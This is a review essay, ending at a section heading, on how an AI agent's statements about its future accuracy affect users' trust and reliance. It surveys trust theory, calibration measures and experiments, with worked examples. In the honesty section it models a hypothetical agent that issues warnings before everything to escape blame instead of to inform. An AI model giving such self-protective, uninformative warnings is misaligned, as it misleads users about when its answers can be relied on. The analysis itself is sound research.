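# How an AI agent's statements about its future accuracy affect users' trust

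## What an agent can say about its future accuracy, and what calibrated trust is

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person with some independence, today usually using a large language model. Suppose an agent has gone through 200 typed contracts for a lawyer and listed each one's expiry date. The next batch contains scanned contracts with handwritten changes. Before starting, the agent tells the lawyer that it will be less accurate on them. The lawyer can then read every scan in full, check a few, or carry on as before.

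The agent's remark is an accuracy forecast, which is a statement about how often or when an agent will be right in work that is still to come or that nobody has checked yet. The agent can make the statement itself, or somebody can display it on the agent's behalf. A forecast can help the lawyer separate the agent's right answers from its wrong ones, or it can simply make the lawyer use the agent less, even when its answers are right. The central question about a warning is which of these effects it has, and several of the usual measures cannot distinguish them.

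### Kinds of forecast

What a user can do with a forecast depends most on its scope. A general warning, such as the line beneath a chatbot's text box saying that the system can make mistakes, tells users that the agent may err but not where or when. A specific warning applies to a particular task, answer or moment, as the remark about the scanned contracts does. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) surveys what agents tell the people who supervise them, and its examples range from general to specific. "Agent has an accuracy of approximately 87%" covers all of an agent's work, a count of how often it is right in ten similar cases covers a class of work, and "I am 67% confident about this assessment" covers one answer. The paper points out that a user who knows an agent scored 99% in testing still does not know whether the current case is the one in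 a hundred that it gets wrong, or whether the case resembles the test cases.

Forecasts also differ in direction. The lawyer's agent forecasts a decline, while an agent that has just given a wrong date may forecast an improvement by promising to read the amendments before the main text from now on. A designer may want a forecast of decline to lower trust that is too high, which researchers call trust dampening. A promise after an error is meant to restore trust (trust repair). Many forecasts give only a level of accuracy, like the 87% above.

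An agent can express how accurate it expects to be in words, numbers, pictures or gestures. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give "I'm not sure, maybe..." as an example of a hedge that a language model could use. A navigation system can draw a widening cone around a predicted path, and a household robot can hesitate and shake its head before it reaches for a glass. Words can be imprecise, since "less accurate" could describe a fall from 95% to 94% or from 95% to 40%. Numbers are more precise, but the user has to know what they measure. Cancro and colleagues describe two studies that both reported that "confidence" affected trust, but one used the word to mean the system's past record and the other to mean how closely the current case matched the system's training data.

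Finally, the statement can come from the agent or its maker. The line under the text box comes from a company, and a user may take it for legal boilerplate, while a remark the agent makes mid-job looks like a comment on that job. Either source can provide the same information. For example, a vendor's manual that lists accuracy as 95% on typed text and 60% on handwriting contains a specific forecast of decline, which the user can read long before the work starts.

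### Trust, reliance and three beliefs

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work builds, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The review draws heavily on *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust between people at work as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See preferred "attitude" because they wanted to distinguish trust from how people then act.

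Reliance is what people then do, such as following the agent's advice or leaving it in control. In Lee and See's scheme, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. The lawyer may distrust the agent's reading of handwriting but use it anyway because the deadline is tonight.

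Mayer and colleagues named three beliefs that trust depends on. Perceived ability is the belief that the other party has the skills for the task. It is specific to a domain, since a good analyst may be poor with customers. Perceived benevolence is the belief that the party wants to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit to itself. Perceived integrity is the belief that the party keeps to principles the trusting person accepts, and it depends partly on how well the party's actions match its words. A person can hold one of these beliefs about someone without holding the others. A mentor known to be honest may know too little about the company to help, and one who is both honest and able may have no particular attachment to the employee who needs help.

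If an agent says it will do badly on handwriting, the lawyer has reason to trust its ability there less, and perhaps to trust its honesty more. The lawyer can later test the prediction by checking the agent's work against the scans.

To apply the three beliefs to machines, Lee and See replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Automation has no intentions in this account. According to Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, benevolence therefore matters to the extent that users see the machine as an extension of the people who designed it or brought it into the workplace. Some philosophers hold that it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI, since real trust needs a party capable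 of good will. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, reply that the psychological question remains, because people find it natural to say that they trust an AI but odd to say that they trust the moon. They distinguish performance trust from moral trust, and treat an AI's apparent sincerity as part of moral trust.

### Calibration, on average and case by case

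Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the agent's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

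Trust needs to match more than the agent's overall level of accuracy, and Lee and See added two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If the agent is right on 95% of typed contracts and 40% of handwritten ones, but the lawyer's confidence in it drops only from 85% to 80%, resolution is poor. Specificity is how far trust is tied to particular parts of the agent's work or particular times. With high functional specificity, the lawyer trusts each part of the work separately, for instance its dates more than its summaries of liability clauses. With high temporal specificity, the lawyer's trust follows the agent's capability from moment to moment and not just its long-run average. A specific warning gives the kind of information that resolution and specificity require, while a general warning covers only the overall level.

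*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) includes a calculation showing that matching reliance to accuracy on average guarantees little about the results. If an AI gets 60 of 90 yes-or-no questions right, and a user follows 60 of its answers and reverses the other 30, reliance and accuracy are both two-thirds. If the 30 reversed answers are the AI's errors, the pair gets all 90 questions right. If the AI was right on all 30, the user has followed 30 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the pair gets only 30 questions right. The range of possible results is at its widest when reliance equals accuracy.

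### How researchers measure calibration

In most experiments, participants answer questions to which the researchers know the answers, and an AI gives advice on each, some of it wrong. The researchers then split the participants' decisions by whether the advice was right. Following wrong advice is overreliance, rejecting right advice is underreliance, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of this kind. Thirteen reported an overreliance rate and eight an underreliance rate. Warnings that help users judge advice better and warnings that put them off the agent altogether both lower the overreliance rate, so that rate alone cannot distinguish between them.

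Another weakness of agreement as a measure is that a user who ignores the AI's advice still agrees with it whenever both reach the same answer. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants therefore answered on their own before seeing the advice, which allows two cleaner measures. Relative AI reliance is how often users switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

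Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, turns such rates into one number for discrimination and another for general willingness to accept advice. Let H be the rate at which users follow right advice and F the rate at which they follow wrong advice, and let z convert a rate into standard units of the normal curve. Then:

- discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F);
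- response bias is c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A user who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is. A positive c means the user generally tends to reject advice, and a negative c means the user tends to accept it. The formulas give no finite value when either rate is 0% or 100%, so a common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied this method to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on topics including skin cancer, deepfake videos and the likelihood that an offender would be arrested again. When the advice contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was right (H) and 20% of the time if it was wrong (F). These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means that people discriminated weakly between right and wrong advice and were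 markedly reluctant to change their minds. The AI was right in 77% of cases across these datasets, so this reluctance made people less accurate.

No value of c suits every job. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the best threshold for correcting an AI's statement as a function of how common errors are and how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless correction. By that standard, users overrely on the AI when their threshold is too lenient for the stakes, and are reflexively suspicious when it is too strict.

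An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even if users get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one format and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. If an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow all of its advice a little more often will raise such a score. A warning that makes them follow all of it a little less often will therefore lower the score, even if they spot errors as well as before.

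These measures also judge each decision by its outcome, and *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects that outcomes depend partly on luck. If an agent is right 95% of the time on some kind of task, a user who follows it acts sensibly even when it is wrong. The paper instead proposes strategy-graded reliance, which counts following the agent as appropriate whenever its expected performance is better than the user's own.

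The data needed for these measures is hard to collect from chatbot conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a reply may be partly right, that a user may keep one sentence and drop the next, and that influence can build up over many turns with no single decision to score. They suggest recording how much of a model's draft remains in the user's final text, how often users check sources, and whether users achieved their goals.

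### What a trust questionnaire leaves out

Many studies only ask people how much they trust a system. But calibration is a relation between trust and capability, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) stresses, and an overall rating measures only trust. A rating of five out of seven may be about right for one agent and far too high for another. Even when compared with the agent's average accuracy, the rating doesn't show whether the user doubts the answers that are wrong. Behavioural counts can also be ambiguous. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers have linked one measure, the number of times users follow an AI, to both trust calibration and appropriate reliance.

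People's ratings of an AI only loosely predict how they use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI correlated at .425 with how often they followed its advice, leaving about four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because of social barriers to approaching an expert.

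*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment with dermatologists in which trust accounted for 5.8% of the variation in reliance. Doctors with higher trust switched to correct advice more often, but they also resisted wrong advice less often. So a lower trust rating after a warning is not evidence that users have become better at catching errors.

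A single trust score can also hide how a forecast changes users' separate beliefs about an agent. Everett and colleagues note that one widely used scale mixes statements about a system's reliability with statements about its integrity. If a warning makes users think an agent is less able but more honest, the two changes can cancel out in the total score.

### A worked example

An invented example illustrates the difference between the two kinds of warning. An agent handles 100 tasks. It is right on 95% of the 80 easy ones and 40% of the 20 hard ones. The user, working alone, is right on 70% of each kind. When the user does not follow the agent, they use their own answer, and all errors are equally serious.

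| What the user does | Right answers from the agent | Right answers from the user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the agent on everything | 80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.40 = 84 | 0 | 84 |
| Ignores a random half of its answers after a general warning | 40 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.40 = 42 | 50 × 0.70 = 35 | 77 |
| Takes over the 20 hard tasks after a perfect specific warning | 80 × 0.95 = 76 | 20 × 0.70 = 14 | 90 |
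| Takes over 15 hard and 10 easy tasks after an imperfect specific warning | 70 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.40 = 68.5 | 25 × 0.70 = 17.5 | 86 |

The user gains an average of 0.30 right answers for each hard task they take over (0.70 − 0.40) and loses 0.25 for each easy one (0.95 − 0.70). The random half contains 10 hard tasks and 40 easy ones, so the user gains 3 right answers and loses 10. With the imperfect warning, the user gains 4.5 and loses 2.5. With these numbers, a specific warning helps as long as more than 5 in 11 of the tasks it flags are hard, and 15 of the 25 tasks flagged by the imperfect warning are. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows that even a less accurate AI may lead to better joint decisions if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply.

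*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a way to divide up the loss from the general warning. The best attainable total is 90. A user who followed only half of the agent's answers, but chose that half well, would follow 50 easy ones and score 47.5 + 35 = 82.5. Of the 13 right answers lost between 90 and 77, 7.5 were lost because the user relied on the agent too little and 5.5 because the user picked the half at random.

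The general warning does harm here because the agent, at 84%, is more accurate than the user. A user who was right 90% of the time alone would score 87% (42 + 45) by ignoring a random half of the agent's answers, three percentage points more than by always following the agent. Users may also respond to a general warning by checking the agent's answers more closely instead of discarding some, which would change the result.

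These users differ clearly in d′, the signal detection measure of how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. After the general warning, the user follows half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so d′ is zero. With the perfect specific warning, the user follows 76 of the 84 right answers and 4 of the 16 wrong ones, and d′ is about 2.0. With the imperfect specific warning, d′ is about 1.1. Even with the perfect warning, the user accepts four wrong answers and rejects eight right ones, because the warning separates hard tasks from easy ones but not wrong answers from right ones within each group. Outcome-based grading counts those twelve decisions as failures, but strategy-based grading does not.

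Simple agreement is far less reliable. Suppose the tasks are yes-or-no questions and the researcher records only whether the user's final answer matches the agent's. The user who ignored a random half of the agent's answers will still match many of the ignored answers by coincidence. This user agrees with 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 85% of the agent's right answers and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 65% of its wrong answers. The 20-point gap looks like discrimination, although the user chose which answers to ignore at random.

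## What theory predicts a warning will do

When an agent warns a lawyer that it will be less accurate on scanned contracts, the lawyer may correct an inflated opinion of it, be less surprised by its errors, conclude that it is a poor agent, or conclude that it is an honest one. These reactions can occur together, but they lead to different predictions about whether the lawyer will keep using the agent's correct answers.

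### Trust dampening

*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) presents the most developed theory of when an agent should play down its own abilities. The paper uses "robot" to include software agents. Its idea of repairing and dampening trust comes from Gottman's research on couples.

In this theory, the agent must estimate how well it will do on the coming task and how well its human partner expects it to do. If the partner expects too much, a failure will violate the partner's trust, so the agent should lower those expectations before it starts. The lawyer has just seen 200 typed contracts go well and may expect the same of the scans, but the agent has reason to expect worse.

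Because an agent can be wrong about how well it will do, De Visser and colleagues apply signal detection theory to its predictions about itself. Studies of advice-taking apply the theory to the user's decisions instead. If the agent predicts a failure and does fail (a hit), its warning has already brought trust closer to the right level, and it can refer back to the warning afterwards. If it predicts a failure but succeeds (a false alarm), the warning may still have prompted the person to guide the work more closely, but an agent that repeatedly underrates itself may lose trust over time. If it fails without predicting it (a miss), it has to repair trust afterwards, for example by apologising. De Visser and colleagues think misses may be the most common case in practice. If the agent neither predicts a failure nor has one, it doesn't need to do anything.

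They also recommend dampening after a lucky guess, after a mistake that nobody noticed, and early in a person's experience with a new machine, when expectations tend to be high. They count a lucky guess as a trust violation because the agent performed differently from how people should expect it to. They call dampening "reactive", which fits a response to a lucky guess or an unnoticed mistake but not a warning given in advance.

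Their list of dampening acts includes:

- warning that one may not perform well under current circumstances;
- expressing low confidence about the current task;
- stating which tasks one cannot do, or the conditions in which one works well;
- asking for help;
- warning early enough for teammates to take over part of the work.

Designers can also show users what a failure looks like or display a record of past performance. Nearly all of this information concerns particular tasks or conditions. The theory therefore gives little support for a general warning that an agent can make mistakes, although people sometimes defend such warnings as a way to lower trust.

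Over time, good acts add to a store of goodwill, which de Visser and colleagues call relationship equity, and bad acts subtract from it. The more of it a person and an agent have built up, the better their relationship can withstand a failure. De Visser and colleagues predict that dampening, which means lowering a user's expectations, will make trust more resilient as long as the agent has good reason to anticipate the errors it warns about. They also predict that false alarms and misses will make trust less accurate, so the benefit depends on how well the agent can forecast its own failures.

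The theory is hard to test as it stands. De Visser and colleagues deliberately left open how to measure trust, and they say the model is not yet ready to run on a computer. They also assume that everyone in the team is sincere and benevolent, so the theory does not cover an agent that warns to avoid blame. They compare a person's trust with the agent's trustworthiness without separating how the person responds to right answers from how they respond to wrong ones.

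### Smaller surprises

One reason to expect a warning to dampen the effect of a later error on trust is that people react to the gap between what they expected and what happened. Expectations are also central to the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model. On this account, a warning lowers trust when the user hears it, but a later error lowers trust less than it otherwise would because the user was prepared for it.

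A simple rule for learning from surprises shows what this does and does not imply. Let the lawyer's trust be the accuracy that the lawyer expects, and suppose that each batch of work closes half of the gap between expectation and result:

new expectation = old expectation + 0.5 × (actual accuracy − old expectation)

Suppose the agent gets 40% of the scans right. A lawyer who heard no warning and expected 95% accuracy lowers that estimate to 67.5%, a fall of 27.5 percentage points. A lawyer who expected 70% because of the warning lowers the estimate to 55%, a fall of 15 points. The warned lawyer's trust falls less, but it is lower both before and after the errors. An experiment that reported only the size of the fall would make the warning seem to protect trust.

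The warned lawyer ends up with more trust only if the errors lower her expectations by less, or lower them for a smaller part of the agent's work. A specific warning can limit the part affected by leading her to keep separate expectations for scans and typed text. The bad batch then lowers her expectation for scans, while her expectation for typed text stays at 95%. A lawyer with a single expectation for everything would expect 67.5% accuracy on the next typed batch, which is far too low for typed text. A general warning gives the lawyer no reason to separate the two.

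Some evidence suggests that surprise affects trust. *Dual Pathways for Human-Machine Trust Calibration* (Huang and Li, 2023), a review of research on robots and algorithms, describes an experiment in which people trusted robots less after the robots departed from a preset route. Everett and colleagues cite work showing that trust falls quickly when algorithms make mistakes on tasks that people consider easy, presumably the mistakes they least expect.

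A more recent experiment weakens the case that surprise at an AI's errors affects how much people use it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compared errors on hard tasks, where people expect a generative AI to fail, with errors on easy tasks, where they do not. Seeing more errors made participants use the AI less, but whether the errors fell on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference to reliance. There was evidence that task difficulty affected how participants' expectations of the AI's performance changed. An exploratory analysis found an effect of task difficulty mainly among people who rarely read or watch material about AI. So a warning may change what users expect and still do little to soften their reaction to errors, particularly among people who already know that AI can fail on easy tasks.

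### The warning as evidence of low ability

The lawyer may also take the warning at face value and conclude that an agent that says it will do badly on handwriting is bad at handwriting. This lowers the agent's perceived ability whether or not errors follow. If no errors follow, the lawyer may not find out that the warning was too pessimistic, especially after taking the scans away from the agent. De Visser and colleagues' worry about false alarms is a milder version of this prediction.

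How a warning changes perceived ability depends on what the user believed before. "Accuracy of approximately 87%" should lower it for someone who assumed 99% but raise it for someone who assumed 70%. The form of the statement can matter too. Huang and Li describe a study in which people judged a robot more reliable when it reported numerical codes they did not understand, because they took the obscurity as a sign of intelligence. A precise percentage might also impress some users, even when it is low.

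If only one of two equally accurate agents gives a warning, a user who sees both may well prefer the one that doesn't, since silence looks like confidence.

A specific warning can improve users' decisions but also make them doubt parts of a system that work well. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants supervised four drones whose software made judgements about images. Participants could check an image before deciding whether the software was right. For some participants all four drones were always right, while for others one drone was right only 70% of the time. Among participants who received information about the drones' accuracy, those with a faulty drone rightly checked it the most, but they also checked the three perfect drones more often, and trusted them less, than participants whose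 drones were all perfect. Even so, participants with a faulty drone were more accurate when they had this information.

Lower perceived ability does not always reduce reliance. In another experiment that Huang and Li review, a robot guided participants to a conference room, taking some by a roundabout route. When an alarm then sounded, every participant followed the robot, including those it had just guided badly.

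### The warning as evidence of honesty

An agent that admits weakness seems to be acting against its own interest, or its maker's, since users may switch to something else. A boastful agent would not have given the warning, so the warning is some evidence that the agent is honest. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives how much more likely users should then think it is that the agent is honest.

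Suppose the lawyer thinks it equally likely that the agent is honest or boastful. Before a bad spell, an honest agent gives a warning with probability 0.9 and a boastful one with probability 0.1. If a warning comes before a bad spell, then:

P(honest | warning) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

Belief in the agent's honesty rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The result depends heavily on the assumption that only honest agents have much reason to warn. A company that fears complaints or lawsuits may build an agent that warns before everything. Adding such agents changes the calculation:

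| Type of agent | Belief before the warning | Probability of warning before a bad spell | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60 |
| Boastful | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 / 0.60 ≈ 0.07 |
| Always warns to escape blame | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 / 0.60 ≈ 0.33 |

The user's belief that the agent is honest now rises only from 0.4 to 0.6. The warning is good evidence that the agent isn't boastful, but it doesn't show whether the agent is honest or protecting itself. The user's suspicion that it is protecting itself grows proportionally more than the belief that it is honest.

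Both calculations also assume that the lawyer already knows a bad spell is coming, though the warning is usually supposed to reveal this. Suppose that one spell in five is bad, and that honest and boastful agents each warn before a good spell with probability 0.1. On hearing a warning, the lawyer should lower the probability that the agent is honest from 0.4 to about 0.30, because most warnings would come from agents that always warn. That probability then rises to 0.6 if the errors arrive and falls to about 0.14 if they don't. An experiment that measures perceived integrity right after a warning could therefore get the opposite result from one that measures it after the errors.

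Repeating the warning does little to help. After two bad spells, each preceded by a warning, the lawyer's belief that the agent is honest is about 0.61. If the agent instead gives one warning before a bad spell and none before the next good one, the lawyer can rule out the type that always warns, and the belief returns to 0.9. A permanent line under a chatbot's text box cannot provide this evidence, because it appears before both good and bad answers. If honest and dishonest companies all display such a line, it is not evidence of honesty.

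The lawyer's view of the agent's motives also affects how useful the warning is. With the same numbers, a warning from an agent known to be honest raises the lawyer's estimate of the probability of a bad spell from 0.20 to 0.69, which may justify reading every scan. A warning from an agent of unknown type raises it only to 0.35, and one from an agent that always warns leaves it at 0.20.

If the honesty account is right, warnings can also lead users to rely too much on answers that come without one. A lawyer who believes that the agent admits its weaknesses has reason to be less careful when it mentions none. This is sensible if the agent forecasts its errors well, but if it misses many of them, the lawyer will accept more of the wrong answers that came without a warning.

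Honesty may also matter less to users than competence. A meta-analysis that Everett and colleagues cite found that an AI's performance predicted trust more strongly for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for chatbots and social robots. Honesty might therefore increase trust more in a conversational agent than in a navigation system.

Users may not judge honesty and ability separately. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reviews evidence of a halo effect in judgements of people, in which a good or bad impression of one trait affects impressions of others. People judged those who had acted immorally to be less competent, even while saying that moral character should not matter to job performance. If the effect also runs from competence to morality, and applies to machines, a warning that makes an agent look less able could make it look less honest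 too. Experiments that measure perceived integrity separately from perceived ability can show whether a warning raises or lowers perceived integrity overall.

### Whether users see motives in software

Describing agents as honest or boastful assumes that users attribute something like motives to software. There is good evidence that people treat machines socially. Everett and colleagues describe a long line of research in which people applied social rules to computers and perceived personalities in them. In one virtual-reality study, people conformed to the moral judgements of AI avatars much as they did to other people's. But someone can follow a social rule, such as being polite to a computer, without believing that the computer could have chosen to lie.

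How far people go beyond social habit seems to depend partly on what others tell them about the system. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested messages that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the companion message changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models. A warning may therefore seem more like a confession when it comes from a product sold as a companion than when it comes from one sold as a tool.

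*Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency* proposes that the more an AI seems able to think, plan and act, the more users' trust depends on their view of the AI itself, and the less on their view of its designer. A user who sees little agency in the software can still take a warning as a sign of honesty, but will credit the company for it. This makes it more plausible that the warning is meant to avoid blame, since a company has legal and reputational interests to protect. Failure also puts more trust at risk when an AI seems more agentic, because people dread betrayal. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* explains that a failure by such an AI feels more like a betrayal than a failure by an ordinary tool. By extension, users may more easily forgive an error they weren't warned about in a spreadsheet than one by an assistant with a name and a voice.

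Some philosophers, including Mark Ryan, reject talk of trusting AI. Ryan's argument, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises it, is that AI has no emotional states and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces such objections to a premise in older philosophical work that trust involves a human being. Other accounts of trust do not require the trusted thing to have motives. The philosopher Thi Nguyen, whose view the Prindle Institute's *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?* discusses, describes trust as an "unquestioning attitude". Climbers trust a rope in this sense when they stop wondering whether it will hold. On this account, the function of a warning is to make the user start questioning again.

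If Ryan is right, a lawyer who admires the agent's honesty is making a mistake, but lawyers may still make it. The philosophical objection also leaves the arithmetic unchanged, because Bayes' rule uses only the probabilities of a warning under different conditions. Replacing "honest" with "gives warnings that track its errors" and "boastful" with "rarely gives warnings" changes none of the numbers. The lawyer then learns how good the agent's forecasts are, which is a fact about its ability. The objection does cast doubt on inferring good character from accurate warnings, and on then trusting the agent in matters that the warnings never covered.

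### Predictions that experiments can test

Predicting behaviour from beliefs requires a further assumption about how trust affects reliance. A common version, hypothesised in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), is that users with low trust will reject more correct advice and users with high trust will accept more wrong advice. If this holds, almost any warning that lowers trust will reduce reliance on wrong advice, so a fall in overreliance fits every account. The accounts differ more in their predictions about correct advice, perceived integrity, and what happens when no error follows the warning.

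The predictions below compare a user who hears a warning with a user of the same agent who does not. Some are inferences from each account's logic, because its proponents did not address all four outcomes.

| Account | Perceived ability | Perceived integrity | Reliance on right advice | Reliance on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dampening | Falls towards the agent's true level | No clear prediction, since the theory assumes sincerity | Changes little if warnings are well timed; falls after repeated false alarms | Falls |
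| Expectation-setting | Falls at the warning, then falls less when errors come | No direct prediction | Lower at first; higher after the errors if the user blames only the flagged kind of work | Lower at first; may be higher after the errors |
| Evidence of low ability | Falls, even if no error follows | Unchanged, or falls through a halo effect | Falls | Falls |
| Evidence of honesty | Falls for flagged work only | Rises if errors follow; may fall if they do not | Falls on flagged work; holds or rises elsewhere | Falls on flagged work; may rise elsewhere |

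## Experiments on general warnings that an AI may be wrong

The simplest test of these predictions is to show a general warning to only some users of an AI, then compare how often each group follows the AI's right advice and its wrong advice. Researchers have often measured something narrower, such as people's opinion of the AI or their errors when its advice was wrong.

### Warnings before a robot makes a mistake

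*Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2010) reports an early experiment in which 317 people watched a 30-second video of one of two delivery robots and then read a short story about it. In the story, Chris, who has a knee injury, asks the robot for a can of Coke. The robot answers either "OK" or "OK, but it might be hard to identify Coke from other sodas", then brings a Sprite. Depending on the version, it then apologises, gives Chris the drink for free, offers to try again, or does nothing to correct the mistake. Participants rated the robot from their own point of view and the service from Chris's.

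| Rating after the error (1 to 5) | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's competence | 3.03 | 3.27 |
| Trust in the robot | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Robot's politeness | 3.53 | 3.73 |
| Liking for the robot | 3.28 | 3.61 |
| Chris's satisfaction | 2.33 | 2.52 |
| Chris's willingness to use the service again | 2.94 | 2.97 |

The first four differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. Lee and colleagues also mark a 0.08 gain in judged service quality as significant, but the standard errors they give for the two averages, 0.09 each, look too large for a gain of that size to be significant.

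Participants gave an average trust rating of 3.81 to a robot that brought the right drink and 2.86 to one that brought the wrong drink with no warning and no remedy. The warning raised trust by 0.28 points, about three-tenths of that 0.95-point difference. None of the three remedies raised trust measurably.

Participants who were warned thought the robot more competent after its error than those who were not, which is evidence against the idea that a warning simply makes a machine look incompetent. A smaller surprise would not produce this result by itself, because under the simple learning rule in the previous section, a warned user still expects less of the agent after the errors than an unwarned user does. The warned participants also rated the task as harder for the robot, so they may have blamed the task for the error.

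The warning may not account for the whole effect, though. In the same versions of the story, the narrator also gave a reason for the mistake, explaining that the robot "is confused because there are multiple cans". The experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the explanation.

Lee and colleagues compared the two answers only in stories where the robot failed. No participant read about a robot that gave the warning and then brought a Coke, so the study cannot show whether an unnecessary warning reduces trust. The ratings also came after the story ended, so they do not show what participants thought between the warning and the error.

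One of the robots looked much more humanlike than the other, yet the mistake lowered ratings of both by similar amounts. This result doesn't support the idea that people forgive an ordinary tool more easily than a humanlike one. But the test was weak, because both robots talked in the story, and participants rated the two as more alike after reading it.

The results provide little evidence about reliance. Participants judged a service that somebody else received in a story, which is the first limitation that Lee and colleagues list. The rating closest to a decision about reliance, Chris's willingness to use the service again, hardly changed. The robot's warning was specific to one task, but there was no second task on which Chris could have relied on the robot more.

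### Handing work to an automated system

Games can measure reliance directly by letting people decide how much work to give a machine. *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* (Khan and Buck, 2019), a report to the US Air Force's research office, describes a game in which 147 participants classified images together with an automated target-detection system. In each of five rounds, participants chose how many images to assign to the system, and their pay depended on the combined result.

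In a game like this, appropriate trust can mean giving the system the number of images that produces the best combined score. Suppose a round has 100 images and the system classifies 70% of its share correctly. The player gets 90% right on their first 40 images but only 60% on any after that, because time runs short. The best choice is to give the system 60 images, for an expected score of 42 + 36 = 78. A player who gives it 80 scores 74, and one who gives it 40 scores 76. A warning that moves a player from 80 images to 60 therefore gains four right answers, but one that moves a player from 60 to 40 loses two. This measure shows whether players rely on the system too much or too little overall. It doesn't show whether they can recognise the system's errors, because they decide how many images to give it, not which of its answers to accept.

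After each round, Khan and Buck's system showed a message acknowledging its errors. The message attributed them to the system itself ("I was not able..."), its developers, or a third-party algorithm, depending on the participant. Half of the conditions used a more reliable system and half a less reliable one. Reliability affected both how many images participants handed over and how they rated the system. The only effect Khan and Buck report for the message's wording is on ratings. Every participant saw an admission of error, so the experiment does not show how admitting errors compares with saying nothing.

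Participants viewed the system more favorably when it blamed itself than when it blamed its developers. Khan and Buck conclude that users treat an automated system as an actor separate from the people who built it. If so, "I may get this wrong" could affect users differently from a notice in the company's name. However, the messages in this study were about past errors, not future ones. Jensen and Khan (2022), in *I'm Only Human*, later studied the effects of trust dampening by humanlike agents, where seeing the system as a separate actor would matter most.

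Another experiment in the Air Force report measured beliefs about ability and integrity separately. It showed each of 163 people one of four videos about a hypothetical drone system. Some videos added information about the system's performance, some about how it worked, and some about both. Information about performance was associated with higher perceived ability, and information about how the system worked was associated with higher perceived ability and integrity. Participants who believed the system was backed by adequate safeguards also rated it higher on ability, benevolence and integrity. Explaining how an agent works may therefore do more to make it look honest than giving an accuracy figure. But the participants only watched a video, so they couldn't check the information against the drone's actual successes and failures.

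A third experiment in the report tested how feedback on the accuracy of a system's warnings affects users. In a drone video game, 57 participants received warnings about possible system failures. After each warning, half of them were told whether it had been a true or a false alarm. Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, this feedback lowered trust and made participants' emotions more negative, but facial-expression software detected fear less of the time in those who received it. Khan and Buck suggest that the lower trust might protect against overreliance on an unreliable system. Whether it does depends on which warnings participants stopped believing, which a trust rating does not measure.

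### Telling users how often the advice is wrong

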